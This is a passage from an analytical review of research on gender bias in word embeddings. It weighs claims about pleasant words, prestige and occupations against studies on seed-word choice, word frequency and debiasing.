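Correlating people's own ratings of prestige with positions on the gender axis would be better, but none of these studies reports that correlation. Jiang's general prestige scale is a reasonable but imperfect substitute, since it explained 44 per cent of the variation in prestige ratings from surveys.

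Survey results conflict on whether people look down on women's jobs. Some of the studies Jiang reviews found that people give male-typed occupations more prestige, and others found no difference. Two found that people rate both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs above mixed ones, and one found the opposite. Part of the disagreement may come from using a single prestige score. If people see women's jobs as less powerful but morally admirable, the two judgments can cancel out.

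Pay is a clearer sign of disadvantage, because jobs dominated by women pay less even when their prestige is similar. For 1960 to 1999, Jiang estimates that lower symbolic value accounts for 22.4 to 25.9 per cent of the negative link between an occupation's association with women and its hourly wage. The estimate adjusts for differences in skill, but it could still be wrong if some unmeasured feature of these jobs lowers both their standing and their pay. By this estimate, other causes account for about three quarters of the link, and these might include employers offering flexible hours in exchange for lower wages.

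### Accuracy as a defence

Census comparisons make it reasonable to argue, at least for the Google News embeddings, that "engineer" lies nearer to men because most engineers are men, and that a tool for describing the world should record this. But the share of women and men in each job leaves about half of the variation in those embeddings unexplained, and more in some others.

A high correlation wouldn't rule out exaggeration either, because doubling the gender association of every occupation would leave the correlation with the workforce unchanged. There is no rule for how large a gap in distance should correspond to a workforce that is 90 per cent male, so nobody can say whether the gap for "engineer" is too wide. Researchers can check only whether evenly split jobs lie near zero and whether the jobs are in the right order.

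The workforce also changes faster than the text that embeddings are trained on. Women's share of American architects rose from 9.5 per cent in 1980 to 28.2 per cent in 2010, yet Jiang found that "architect" became slightly more associated with men between the 1990s and the 2010s. The job titles for professors and instructors of medical science were still associated with men in the 1980s, when more than 70 per cent of the people in those jobs were women. In general, the highest-paid occupations kept their male association as women entered them, while low- and middle-paid jobs became more associated with women. Jiang suggests that people picture the top of a profession, where men still predominate. An embedding can therefore be fairly accurate overall but out of date about some of the best-paid jobs.

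### The symmetry argument and its limits

Rozado's most general argument is that critics have to apply the same definition of bias to "murderer" as to "programmer", whichever definition they choose. This argument does not depend on how prestige and gender correlate.

This objection to a double standard in describing embeddings is sound, and it also applies to claims about stereotype. Critics who object that "architect" leans further towards men than the workforce justifies should object to the same thing in "janitor".

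The symmetry doesn't hold in a product such as a hiring tool, which compares applicants with the names of jobs and so needs job words that favour neither sex. Otherwise the male lean of "programmer" can decide between equally qualified candidates, as in the search that ranked John's page above Mary's. The true proportion of male programmers doesn't justify this, because the tool already has each applicant's qualifications. The male lean of "murderer" has little effect on the ranking of applicants because "murderer" isn't a job title.

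The male lean of "janitor" and "plumber" matters in hiring, but not in the way Rozado's argument requires. It hurts women who apply for those jobs, however little prestige the jobs have, just as the female lean of "nurse" hurts men who apply for nursing jobs. When a tool ranks applicants, the sex that the job word favours determines who is disadvantaged, and the job's prestige affects only how much the applicant stands to lose.

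Prestige matters more when a tool recommends job vacancies. Such a tool might recommend janitorial as well as engineering jobs to men, so whether women do worse overall depends on the pay and prospects of all the jobs it recommends to each sex.

Other software, such as a program that screens tenants or flags threatening messages, might compare text about a person with words for crime like "murderer". A man's name could then count against him. The fact that most murderers are men would no more excuse this than the fact that most programmers are men would excuse counting a woman's name against her when she applies for a programming job.

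## Whether closeness to pleasant words is an advantage for women

Rozado found that positive words tend to lie nearer to words for women than negative words do, and counts this as bias against men. A common reply is that people can be fond of women without respecting them, so closeness to pleasant words may be a stereotype rather than an advantage. Later research found that embeddings do place pleasant words slightly nearer to words for women, but that many of these pleasant words concern looks, and that words for power and control are slightly nearer to words for men.

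### Pleasantness and power in 20,000 words

Caliskan and colleagues tested the overall claim in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (2022), using two of Rozado's seven embeddings, GloVe and fastText, which were trained on 840 billion and 600 billion words from web pages. In each, they scored almost 20,000 English words for gender association with the one-word version of WEAT, using eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and their male equivalents.

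The 20,000 words came from the NRC-VAD lexicon, for which crowd workers judged every word on three scales: valence (how pleasant it is), dominance (how much control rather than submission it conveys) and arousal (how much activity rather than passivity it conveys). The workers compared words and picked the highest and lowest on each scale, which gives more consistent results than rating each word out of ten.

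The table shows the rank correlations between these ratings and gender association. A positive correlation means that words with higher ratings tend to be more closely associated with women.

| Embedding and words | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, whole lexicon | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| fastText, whole lexicon | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| GloVe, only words with a large gender association | 0.17 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
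| fastText, only words with a large gender association | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The valence column confirms the direction of Rozado's result with a different lexicon and different seed words. The dominance column supports his critics. The two embeddings disagree about which effect is larger. In GloVe, the link between men and dominance is nearly three times as strong as the link between women and pleasantness, and in fastText it is half as strong. Someone who cited only one embedding could therefore make either effect look like the main one. (The running text of the paper gives 0.09 for valence and −0.19 for dominance, which differ slightly from the GloVe figures in its tables.)

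These effects are small. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in the ranks, and one of 0.07 for half a per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more pleasant of two random words lies further towards women 52 per cent of the time in GloVe and 55 per cent in fastText. The more dominant of two random words lies further towards men 57 per cent of the time in GloVe and 52 per cent in fastText.

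The simple correlations hide part of the pattern, because pleasant words also tend to be dominant ones. Valence and dominance have a correlation of 0.49 in the lexicon. If pleasant words lean towards women and dominant words towards men, the two tendencies partly cancel out in words that are both. A partial correlation estimates the link between gender and valence among words that are equally dominant:

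(0.07 + 0.20 × 0.49) / √[(1 − 0.20²)(1 − 0.49²)] ≈ 0.20

The figure is 0.20 in both GloVe and fastText. Among equally pleasant words, the partial correlation between female association and dominance is about −0.27 in GloVe and −0.16 in fastText. This strengthens both sides' claims, and the two embeddings agree more closely than the table suggests. A gentle compliment tends to be closer to words for women than an equally pleasant but powerful one. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variance.

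### Where "wonderful" belongs

None of these correlations shows that pleasant words lie nearer to women than to men, and many pleasant words do not. Caliskan and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe leaned male, so the masculine default seen in words like "person" extends to everyday vocabulary. The share was 93 per cent for the top 100 words and 55 per cent for the top 100,000. In fastText, 65 per cent of the top 1,000 leaned male. About a quarter of the male-leaning words in GloVe's top 1,000 had a negligible effect size, below 0.2.

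Among the 1,000 most frequent words that people had rated for pleasantness, the correlation between pleasantness and female association in GloVe was 0.16. If 77 per cent of those words are also closer to men than to women, then roughly 73 per cent of the more pleasant half are, compared with 81 per cent of the less pleasant half. Women would then have a relative advantage in pleasantness, but most pleasant words would still be closer to men.

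To see which topics lie near each gender, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with at least a medium female association and the 1,000 most frequent with at least a medium male one. They used a program to sort each set into 11 clusters of similar words, then named the clusters by hand. Two of the female clusters consisted of sexual profanities and pornographic terms. Others covered beauty, fashion, luxury, celebrities and modelling, cooking, and health and relationships. The male clusters included two for engineering, two for sport, and one each for big technology companies, religion, and war and violence.

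The beauty cluster contains many of the compliments, including "charming", "delightful", "elegant", "lovely" and "wonderful", along with words for earrings, handbags and wedding dresses. A sentiment lexicon would count each of these compliments as positive. Some of their closeness to words for women may come from web shops describing clothes and jewellery, and that part would be weak evidence of how people regard women.

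The sexual clusters are harder to describe as an advantage. Besides obscenities, they contain ordinary words such as "girl", "teen" and "Mom", because these words often appear on pornographic pages. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already cited research showing that English has many more words that sexualize women than words that sexualize men. Among the male clusters, "CEO" and "Chairman" appear with men's first names. But another male cluster contains "kill" and "terror", and Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge "explicit, unique, negative stereotypes for both groups".

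The researchers also expected verbs to lean towards men, because of the stereotype that men are active, and adjectives to lean towards women, because people treat women as exceptions to the default and so describe them more. Adjectives did lean towards women in both embeddings. In GloVe, 857 of the 10,000 most frequent female-leaning words were adjectives, compared with 495 of the 10,000 most frequent male-leaning words. Verbs matched the expectation less well. Nouns made up more than three quarters of both GloVe lists, although the paper's abstract describes the top male words as "typically verbs", and the female list had more verbs than the male one (769 to 594). The male list of 10,000 contained more verbs only in fastText.

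### Praise and blame in 3.5 million books

An embedding compares the contexts in which words appear, so it can place "brutal" near "man" even if nobody ever wrote "brutal man". Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* by not using embeddings. They used a program's grammatical analysis of 3.5 million digitized books to extract about 37 million cases of an adjective describing a noun, often one like "wife", "king" or "waitress". Their statistical model estimated which adjectives writers use unusually often for each sex, and whether they use them in a positive, negative or neutral sense.

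These are the first five adjectives in each list:

| | Used of women | Used of men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | pretty, fair, beautiful, lovely, charming | faithful, responsible, adventurous, grand, worthy |
| Negative | horrible, destructive, notorious, dreary, ugly | unjust, dumb, violent, weak, evil |

Hoyle and colleagues checked the impression that writers praise women's appearance and men's conduct. They compared the 200 most distinctive adjectives in each category with an existing classification of adjectives by meaning. The adjectives for women more often concerned the body and the emotions, and the difference was statistically significant.

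The totals for positive and negative adjectives were much more even. Among the most distinctive adjectives for men, 34 per cent were positive, 30 per cent negative and 36 per cent neutral. The only significant difference was that men's adjectives were more often neutral than women's. This result gives little support to Rozado's claim that men get the worse words overall, although the test may have been too coarse to detect a difference as small as the one he found.

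Rozado left open whether the negative words near men describe bad character or suffering, and the lists help answer that. Of the 25 most distinctive negative adjectives for men, more than half are criticisms of their conduct, including "violent", "dishonest", "wicked" and "abusive". The negative list for women has more words for misfortune, such as "widowed", "infected" and "unhappy", along with insults such as "haughty" and "hysterical". In these books, at least, writers portray men as wrongdoers more often than as victims, which suggests that some of the negativity towards men is hostile.

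The books cover a long period, and Hoyle and colleagues pooled all the years. Words such as "feudal" and "Merovingian" in the lists for men suggest that much of the text is history, with its kings and tyrants. The results also partly match modern stereotypes. For 300 adjectives that people had classified as typical of men or women, the rank correlation with the model was a modest 0.33. Some mismatches are easy to explain. For example, people consider "effeminate" a feminine word, but the books use it only of men.

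### Liking without respect

Psychologists found the same pattern in people well before anyone found it in embeddings. In 1989 and 1994, Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic published studies of attitudes towards the sexes that seemed to contradict the assumption that people are prejudiced against women. They compared people's "general evaluation of this social group", as their 1994 chapter puts it, with evaluations of men (quoted in Purple Motes' *no women-are-wonderful effect*, 2014, a polemical blog post). People rated women more favourably, mostly on traits like helpful, kind, gentle and warm. This is called the women-are-wonderful effect, and Caliskan and colleagues present their valence result as further evidence for it.

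Like Rozado's correlation, an overall rating of this kind can miss differences in which good qualities people see in women and in men. *Bad but Bold* (2004), a study of 8,360 people in 16 nations, found that people saw men's traits as less positive than women's but more powerful. This pattern closely matches the valence and dominance results in embeddings.

Peter Glick and Susan Fiske proposed that affection for women can itself be part of the prejudice against them. In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996), they distinguish hostile sexism, or antipathy towards women, from benevolent sexism. Bernard's glossary entry *benevolent sexism* quotes their definition of the term as attitudes that view women stereotypically and in restricted roles but are "subjectively positive in feeling tone (for the perceiver)". For example, a manager might keep a woman off a demanding project to spare her the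 stress. Glick later described such attitudes as ones that "simultaneously idealize but subordinate women as men's dependents".

Bolukbasi and colleagues brought this idea into the debate about embeddings but got a detail wrong. They write that benevolent sexists perceive women as "helpful or intimacy-seeking". In the original definition, the sexist person is the one who helps and seeks intimacy, for example by carrying a woman's bags or confiding in her.

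Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that a link with "attractive" can harm women if it weakens their link with "professional". The mathematics doesn't require one link to weaken the other. If the vectors for "attractive" and "professional" are at right angles, "woman" can have a cosine of 0.3 with "attractive" and still have a cosine as high as 0.95 with "professional". The trade-off might still occur in the text used to train the embedding, because a writer who describes a woman's dress has less space to describe her work, but Bolukbasi and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

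Research on leadership explains more clearly how a flattering stereotype can do harm. In *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, Eagly and Karau argue that people expect women to be kind and leaders to be forceful. As a result, they say, people see women as less suited to lead and judge a woman who behaves like a leader less favourably than a man who does the same. In related work described in the magazine *The Psychologist*, Laurie Rudman and colleagues found that women who act assertively seem more competent but less likeable.

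*Are leader stereotypes masculine?* (2011) states that the damage that stereotypes do to women leaders does not come from mainly negative beliefs, since people regard women as "the nicer, kinder sex". It also cites a survey of 705 women at or above the level of vice president in large American companies, 72 per cent of whom agreed that stereotypes about women's roles and abilities hold women back. The survey shows only what these women believe about the cause, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

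If the theory is right, the closeness of "gentle" to "woman" would help women little when a company uses an embedding to search for a leader, and the closeness of words about dominance to "man" would help men. The same associations would favour women in a search for a nurse or a childminder.

The stereotype of women as nice but incapable is also partly out of date, though an embedding trained on older text may preserve it. According to Eagly, Americans now tend to believe that women and men are similar in competence, but they still attribute more agency, meaning drive and assertiveness, to men. *Behind Closed Doors* (2026) argues that people also question women's niceness, suspecting that women are less kind in private than in public and attributing some women's success to manipulation or seduction.

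### Rich women and poor women

Averages for "women" can hide large differences among women. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024), Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues placed 100 character traits on three axes in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages: from women to men, from poor to rich, and from Black to white. Before any adjustment, 65 of the traits lay nearer to men. Only 5 lay nearer to both women and Black people, while 59 lay nearer to both men and white people. The researchers then rescaled the positions so that each combination of groups had a comparable number of traits, and calculated the share of each combination's traits that was positive.

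| Group | Positive traits (per cent) | Traits high in dominance (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich women | 78 | 74 |
| Rich men | 70 | 70 |
| Poor men | 28 | 28 |
| Poor women | 18 | 18 |
| White men | 56 | 56 |
| White women | 50 | 50 |
| Black women | 48 | 44 |
| Black men | 43 | 43 |

Class matters far more than sex in this embedding, as it did in Rozado's tests. The share of positive traits differs by 60 percentage points between rich and poor women, but by 8 and 10 points between women and men of the same class. Rich women have a slightly larger share than rich men, while poor women have a smaller share than poor men. The paper's text describes rich men as the group with the most positive traits, but its figures for this embedding show a higher share for rich women.

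Each group has only about 20 to 30 traits, so a gap of 8 or 10 points is a difference of two or three words. The percentages are consistent with 22 positive traits out of 45 on the female side and 28 out of 55 on the male side, or 49 and 51 per cent. Among character traits, then, the female advantage in pleasantness disappears. This suggests the advantage in the big lexicons comes partly from words for things other than character, such as flowers, jewellery and food.

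Some of the class gap may arise because "poor" also means "bad", as in "poor service", which could pull unpleasant traits towards the poor end of the axis. The researchers used 12 words for each class, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

The results also depend on the kind of model. Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the analysis with BERT, a language model that computes a new vector for a word in each sentence. These results favored the female groups: rich women had the most traits and the most positive ones, and white women had more traits than white men. The researchers suggest that a combination such as "rich woman" stands out in BERT because both words appear together in the sentence.

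### What result could count against the claim

Critics can call it benevolent sexism when pleasant words lie nearer to women, but they would also call it bias against women if unpleasant words did. A defender of Rozado could fairly ask what result would count against the claim of bias against women. If no result would, the claim does not describe the embedding, since it would be equally true of every embedding. The defender could add that critics count "brilliant" near men as a straightforward advantage for men and do not ask what it displaces.

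Research on attitudes towards men strengthens the objection. *Bad but Bold* argues that both hostility and benevolence towards men help to sustain inequality between the sexes. Glick and Fiske say the same of hostility and benevolence towards women. Together, these theories treat liking or disliking either sex as a support for the same inequality.

As psychology, the theory can answer the objection, because its supporters made predictions that could have failed. People who score high on benevolent sexism tend to score high on hostile sexism too, which one would not expect if benevolence were simply goodwill. Glick and Fiske, in *An ambivalent alliance* (2001), drew on questionnaires from more than 15,000 people in 19 nations. They describe benevolent sexism as offering protection and affection "to women who embrace conventional roles", which would explain why the same person can be hostile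 to women who don't. They also found less equality in countries where benevolent attitudes were stronger, when they could have found more. A comparison of fewer than 20 countries is weak evidence of cause, since they differ in wealth, religion and much else.

None of these predictions concerns embeddings, so anyone who applies the theory to embeddings needs a test that it could fail there too. One test is whether, among equally pleasant words, the more powerful ones (those higher in dominance) lean towards men, as they should if the complaint that women get only the soft compliments is right. They did in both embeddings, though weakly. Hoyle and colleagues' adjectives support the complaint more convincingly, because writers praised women's conduct less often than men's. The 100 character traits give it less support. Going by the percentages, about 47 per cent of the traits on the female side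 and 51 per cent of those on the male side were high in dominance, a difference of about two words.

Closeness to pleasant words is not by itself evidence of bias against women, and calling it benevolent sexism doesn't change that. Critics have to show that the pleasant words are limiting or that they displace useful ones.

They also have to apply the same test to men. "Brave" and "gallant" are among the most distinctive compliments for men in the books Hoyle and colleagues studied, and such praise can push men towards danger, just as "gentle" can push women towards care work. The theory of ambivalent sexism allows for harm to men. Bareket and Fiske write that this sexism also restricts men's opportunities and affects their well-being, despite their social privilege.

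### Pleasant words and the pay gap

Comparing places is another way to test whether closeness to pleasant words is an advantage for women. Women should be closer to pleasant words in more equal places if the closeness reflects esteem, and in less equal places if it reflects praise offered to women in place of equality.

In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained a separate word2vec embedding on English-language tweets from each of 99 countries, each American state and Washington, D.C. They measured how much more strongly various words were associated with women than with men in each place, and compared this with official statistics on pay, politics, education and health. The tweets are from 2018, so the results describe Twitter as it was then.

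The overall gap between the sexes tended to be smaller in countries where words like "excellent" and "outstanding" leaned further towards women (explaining 12 per cent of the variance), and larger in countries where "pretty" did (19 per cent). This is what one would expect if praise for ability helps women but praise for looks doesn't.

These figures should be treated with some caution. Random sets of words reached 9 per cent, not far below the figure for "excellent". Friedman and colleagues singled out "pretty" because it had the strongest link of any word, and the best result from a whole vocabulary will look impressive partly by luck. "Pretty" also means "fairly", as in "pretty good". Native speakers may use it that way more often, which would make the word more neutral in English-speaking countries, many of which have relatively small gender gaps.

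The American results are better for Rozado's side, because pleasant words near women went with better conditions for women. Friedman and colleagues looked for adjectives whose gender association varied with the pay gap from state to state. Those that leaned further towards women in states with more equal pay were clearly more pleasant on average, and more dominant, than those that did so in states with wider gaps. The same pattern appeared for women's share of the workforce, of state legislators, and of degrees in maths and computing. Words for threats, such as "dangerous" and "toxic", leaned further towards women in states with wider pay gaps and accounted for 51 per cent of the variance.

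Surveys suggest that warm feelings towards women are not a sign of their advantage. *Catching Up with Wonderful Women* reports that the women-are-wonderful effect is smaller in more egalitarian societies, mainly because equality improves men's image more than women's. If the effect reflected an advantage for women, we would expect it to be largest in the most equal countries.

The two findings may be compatible. The surveys compare overall opinions of women and men, and much of the warmth towards women concerns kindness. The adjectives in the American study were high in both dominance and pleasantness, and since the two qualities usually go together, either could explain the link with pay. Friedman and colleagues did not separate them, which they could do by testing pleasant but submissive adjectives on their own. If words like "gentle" also lean further towards women in the states with more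 equal pay, that would support Rozado's reading of pleasant words as an advantage.

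## How far the results depend on word lists and word frequency

Researchers must choose which words represent women and men and which words count as positive, and these choices can shrink, remove or even reverse a gender association. The association between positive words and women is especially sensitive to these choices because it is small. The ranking of occupations in the Google News embedding is less sensitive, but the link between men's names and careers weakens with a longer list of names.

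### Where seed words come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. They use "seeds" for any list that stands for a concept, such as female words or unpleasant words. Seven of the papers took words from the text they were studying, seven reused lists from earlier research on bias, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Some papers did more than one of these. The reasons for a choice were often unclear, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

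Some word lists favor the result they are supposed to test. A list for domestic work contains "mom" and "mum", which will lie near words for women regardless of who does the housework in the text. WEAT's unpleasant words include "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", so a group can be rated as unpleasant because its members are often ill or in prison, even if nobody dislikes them.

To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on Goodreads book reviews. They measured how close six published lists of female words, including those of Bolukbasi and colleagues and Caliskan and colleagues, were to the average of WEAT's unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for reviews of romances but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography. A comparison of how negatively reviewers write about women in the two genres would therefore show a clear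 difference with some lists and none with others.

One of the six lists consisted of jobs such as "nanny" and "socialite", an odd way to define women. The reviews were also a small body of text, but Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the large Google News embedding. They did not test male lists alongside the female ones, so their experiment can't show whether changing the seed words would reverse a comparison between women and men.

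The lists also differ in how well they separate the sexes. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between two lists and measured how far apart the lists were in that ranking, from 0 (no separation) to 1. Lists of common words for relatives, such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.91, while lists with rarer words, such as "sororal" and "fraternal", scored 0.38.

When they also shuffled the pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find the gender direction, so that "she" might go with "son" instead of "he", the single dominant direction disappeared. Shuffling doesn't affect Rozado's axis or WEAT, because both combine all the words on each side before comparing the sides, so it doesn't matter how the words are paired.

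### Why "male" can lean towards women

Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "male" lies on the female side of their gender direction, although "female" lies further along. They speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" and "she was assaulted by the male" were the reason. Writers tend to specify that someone is male when the reader might expect a woman, or when a woman is also in the story.

"Husband" shows the same pattern. *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that scored words in eight languages and found that "husband" leaned female in all of them. This is probably because people mostly mention husbands when they write about wives. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research that found the word significantly more often in Wikipedia articles about women.

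An axis can still work with such words, because it depends on the difference between the two poles. But some pairs work better than others. Bolukbasi and colleagues' test with crowd workers' words covered ten pairs in all, and these are the shares that six of them classified correctly:

| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
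| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

The pair "female" and "male" did worst of the ten pairs on stereotypes. This matters because "male" and "males" are half of the male seed words on Rozado's axis from "man" to "woman".

This suggests that crime reporting may partly explain his main result, the negative words near men. Police and reporters often call suspects "males" or "men", as in "two males fled the scene", so these words may have picked up neighbours such as "robbery" and "stabbed" from crime reports. None of the studies here tests this directly.

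First names offer an indirect test because they are much less typical of police descriptions, and Rozado's axis built from names was close to neutral in five of seven embeddings. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* reports a similar result for one of the seven, the GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and news. It compares names with words for positive and negative emotions from LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into categories. With the short lists of names from WEAT, men's names were slightly more positive than women's. With a much longer list of baby names, the paper first reports no clear difference and later reports that the small male advantage held there too, but neither version supports a general bias against men.

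The neutral result for names is unlikely to be due to names carrying too little information about gender. Classification using "Mary" and "John" was poor for words like "waitress", but it was correct for 87 per cent of the stereotypes.

Still, the crime-report hypothesis can explain only part of Rozado's result. Newspapers also print suspects' names, so names should have ended up near some of the same words. Positive words also leaned towards women on most of his other gender axes, and crime reports rarely describe suspects with words such as "uncle". Rebuilding the axis without "male" and "males", or retraining the embedding on text without crime reports, would be a better test. Rozado did remove seed words, but he picked them at random and averaged the results.

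The long list of baby names also weakens a well-known result on the other side of the debate. With the WEAT names, the researchers confirmed that men's names were closer to work and women's names to family, but with the longer list they found "only minor differences between the two". Caliskan and colleagues' effect size of 1.81 came from eight names for each sex, all familiar ones such as "John" and "Amy". A long list probably includes rare names with unreliable vectors, which would blur a real difference. If that explanation is accepted for work and family, it has to be accepted for sentiment too.

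### Replacing two words in the lexicon

In the invented six-word lexicon used earlier to explain the method, positive words leaned towards women with a correlation of 0.68. Suppose its compiler had included "brave" instead of "lovely" and "hysterical" instead of "cruel". Each new word has the same label as the word it replaces, since "brave" is positive and "hysterical" is negative, and the other four words keep their positions.

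| Word | Label | Position on the axis | Rank of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| murderer | negative | −0.15 | 1 |
| brave | positive | −0.10 | 2 |
| honest | positive | −0.02 | 3 |
| sad | negative | 0.04 | 4 |
| kind | positive | 0.12 | 5 |
| hysterical | negative | 0.15 | 6 |

With the second lexicon and the same embedding, the positive words have an average rank of 3.33 and the negative words 3.67, and the correlation is −0.10. The first lexicon had a compliment for women's looks and an insult for men's conduct, while the second has a compliment for men's courage and an insult for women's emotions.

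Consistently favouring one kind of word can change the result for a lexicon of thousands, though two words alone make no difference. If a large lexicon has a correlation of 0.1, a random positive word lies further towards women than a random negative word 56 per cent of the time. Replacing about 22 per cent of the positive words with words like "brave", for which the figure is only 30 per cent, would bring the overall figure down to 50 per cent and remove the correlation. In a lexicon the size of Rozado's main one, that would be about 400 words.

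A compiler can skew a word list this way without meaning to. One who starts from product reviews will collect many words like "elegant", while one who starts from obituaries or military history will collect many words like "gallant". Rozado's use of 17 lexicons guards against the quirks of any one compiler, but less well against a preference that many of them share, such as counting kindness as positive more often than strength.

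### Why thousands of words give tiny p-values

Rozado notes that his p-values are often extremely small because his main lexicon is so large. For a correlation r among n words, the test depends roughly on

z = r × √(n − 1)

and the p-value falls very quickly as z rises. The square root is about 60 for 3,623 words and only 7 for 50.

This calculation also assumes that each word is a separate piece of evidence, but words come in families. A lexicon may contain "cruel", "cruelly" and "cruelty", which have the same label and similar vectors. If one of them lies towards men, the others probably do too, and the second and third add little. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it by dividing the sample size by

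1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each family and ρ is how strongly its members resemble each other. If words came in families of ten with a resemblance of 0.5, the divisor would be 5.5, and 3,623 words would be worth about 659. These two figures are invented, but they give an idea of how much the assumption matters:

| Correlation | p-value with 50 separate words | With 3,623 separate words | With 3,623 words in families |
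|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 2 in a billion | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | practically zero | 3 in 10 million |

A correlation of 0.2 would easily remain significant after the correction, but one of 0.05 would not. Rozado calls the lean towards women mild, so some of the results he marks as significant might not be significant in a test that allowed for families of words.

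Some of his seven embeddings also share training text, so their agreement is partly due to that overlap and they don't count as seven independent pieces of evidence. Three were trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and two others include Wikipedia.

WEAT has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its eight career words include "executive", "management", "professional" and "business", which occur in much the same sentences, so they contain less information than eight unrelated words would. Its p-values also indicate only whether a pattern is likely to be an accident. A difference can have a tiny p-value and still be too small to matter to anyone who uses the embedding. In a product that ranks thousands of CVs, even a difference that isn't statistically significant in a list of eight words could matter.

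### Common words drift towards "he"

Word frequency causes a different kind of error that more data does not remove. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) sorted the words in two ready-made embeddings by frequency. In the GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and news, roughly the 3,200 most frequent words tended to lean strongly towards men, while rarer words leaned towards women on average. In the Google News embedding, a large shift towards men appeared only among the 100 most frequent words.

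To test whether common words really have more to do with men, Valentini and colleagues put all the words in English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, in random order. This kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so "football" occurred near "he" only by chance. They did this five times, trained new embeddings on the scrambled text and averaged the results. Common words still leaned towards men, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Because the scrambled text contained no stereotypes, the method itself must have produced the pattern.

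Common words may be closer to "he" than to "she" because of how often these two seed words occur. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and embeddings tend to place frequent words near other frequent words.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested the effect of word frequency by deleting random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word occurred a million, then 100,000, then 10,000 times. The frequency of "she" hardly changed. Since the deletions were random, the remaining sentences with "he" were about the same things as before. Yet in GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" appeared female, even more so than "hostess", and "lioness" could appear more male than "wrestler". In fastText, every word ended up on the female side. Skip-gram was steadier, with changes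 mainly in the most common words.

The effect of word frequency casts doubt on some of the evidence for a masculine default. Caliskan and colleagues found that the most common words in GloVe leaned male far more often than rarer ones, but Valentini and colleagues found a similar pattern using scrambled text. Bailey and colleagues' finding that "person" is closer to "man" than to "woman" is less vulnerable to this problem, because their words for men were not significantly more frequent than their words for women.

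Word frequency probably also distorts the occupation results from the Google News embedding very little, since few if any job names are among the 100 most common words. In GloVe, the distortion extends to much less common words. That might be one reason Garg and colleagues found that GloVe matched the gender makeup of the workforce so poorly, though they did not test this.

Rozado did not control for word frequency, which could have distorted his result in either direction. If the positive words in a lexicon are more common than the negative ones, the distortion pushes them towards men and hides part of their lean towards women. If they are rarer, it exaggerates the lean. Caliskan and colleagues' GloVe results are weak evidence that frequency hides some of the lean, since the link between pleasantness and women was stronger among the most frequent words than across the whole lexicon. Rozado's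 choice of seed words may also have limited the distortion, because in Wikipedia "man" is only about twice as common as "woman", and "female" is more common than "male".

Another advantage of his correlations is that they depend only on the order of the words, so they hardly change if the frequency of the seed words moves the whole vocabulary in one direction, as roughly happened in fastText. Such a shift can, however, change whether a word like "janitor" or "engineer" lies nearer to men than to women.

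Valentini and colleagues prefer a measure that counts words directly:

log [ chance of the word near female words / chance of the word near male words ]

If a word makes up 30 of every million words near female seed words and 15 of every million near male ones, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.69. In tests, this measure showed no clear dependence on word frequency, although it leaned slightly towards men throughout, even in scrambled text. Because it counts only words that occur near each other, phrases such as "male nurse" can distort the score.

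### Associations that survive without the axis

A measurement along a single axis can also miss associations. Gonen and Goldberg studied embeddings from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias. In the version made by Bolukbasi and colleagues, every supposedly neutral word has a position of exactly zero on the gender axis, so any test that uses only that axis will find no bias in those words. Yet the most strongly gendered words still fell into two groups, as described earlier. The same happened with a version of GloVe trained by other researchers to keep gender in one separate number. Even with that number removed, a program sorted the words by gender with 85.6 per cent accuracy.

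So much remains because the average occupation has an overlap of only 0.08 with the gender direction. Removing that direction takes away 0.08², or about 0.6 per cent, of the vector's squared length. If two such occupations lean towards the same gender and have a cosine similarity of 0.400, the removal lowers it to about 0.396.

Gonen and Goldberg then trained a program on 1,000 words labelled by their original gender association and had it classify 4,000 others. It was right 89 per cent of the time in the corrected Google News embedding, compared with 98 per cent in the original. They also repeated the WEAT comparisons with first names. Men's names were still closer to career words and women's names to family words, and the differences for maths and science also remained statistically significant.

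One proposal is to measure a word's gender association by the share of nearby words that originally leaned male, instead of by the word's position on the gender axis. For occupations, this share had a correlation of 0.61 with the original axis positions after the embedding was corrected, down from 0.75 before.

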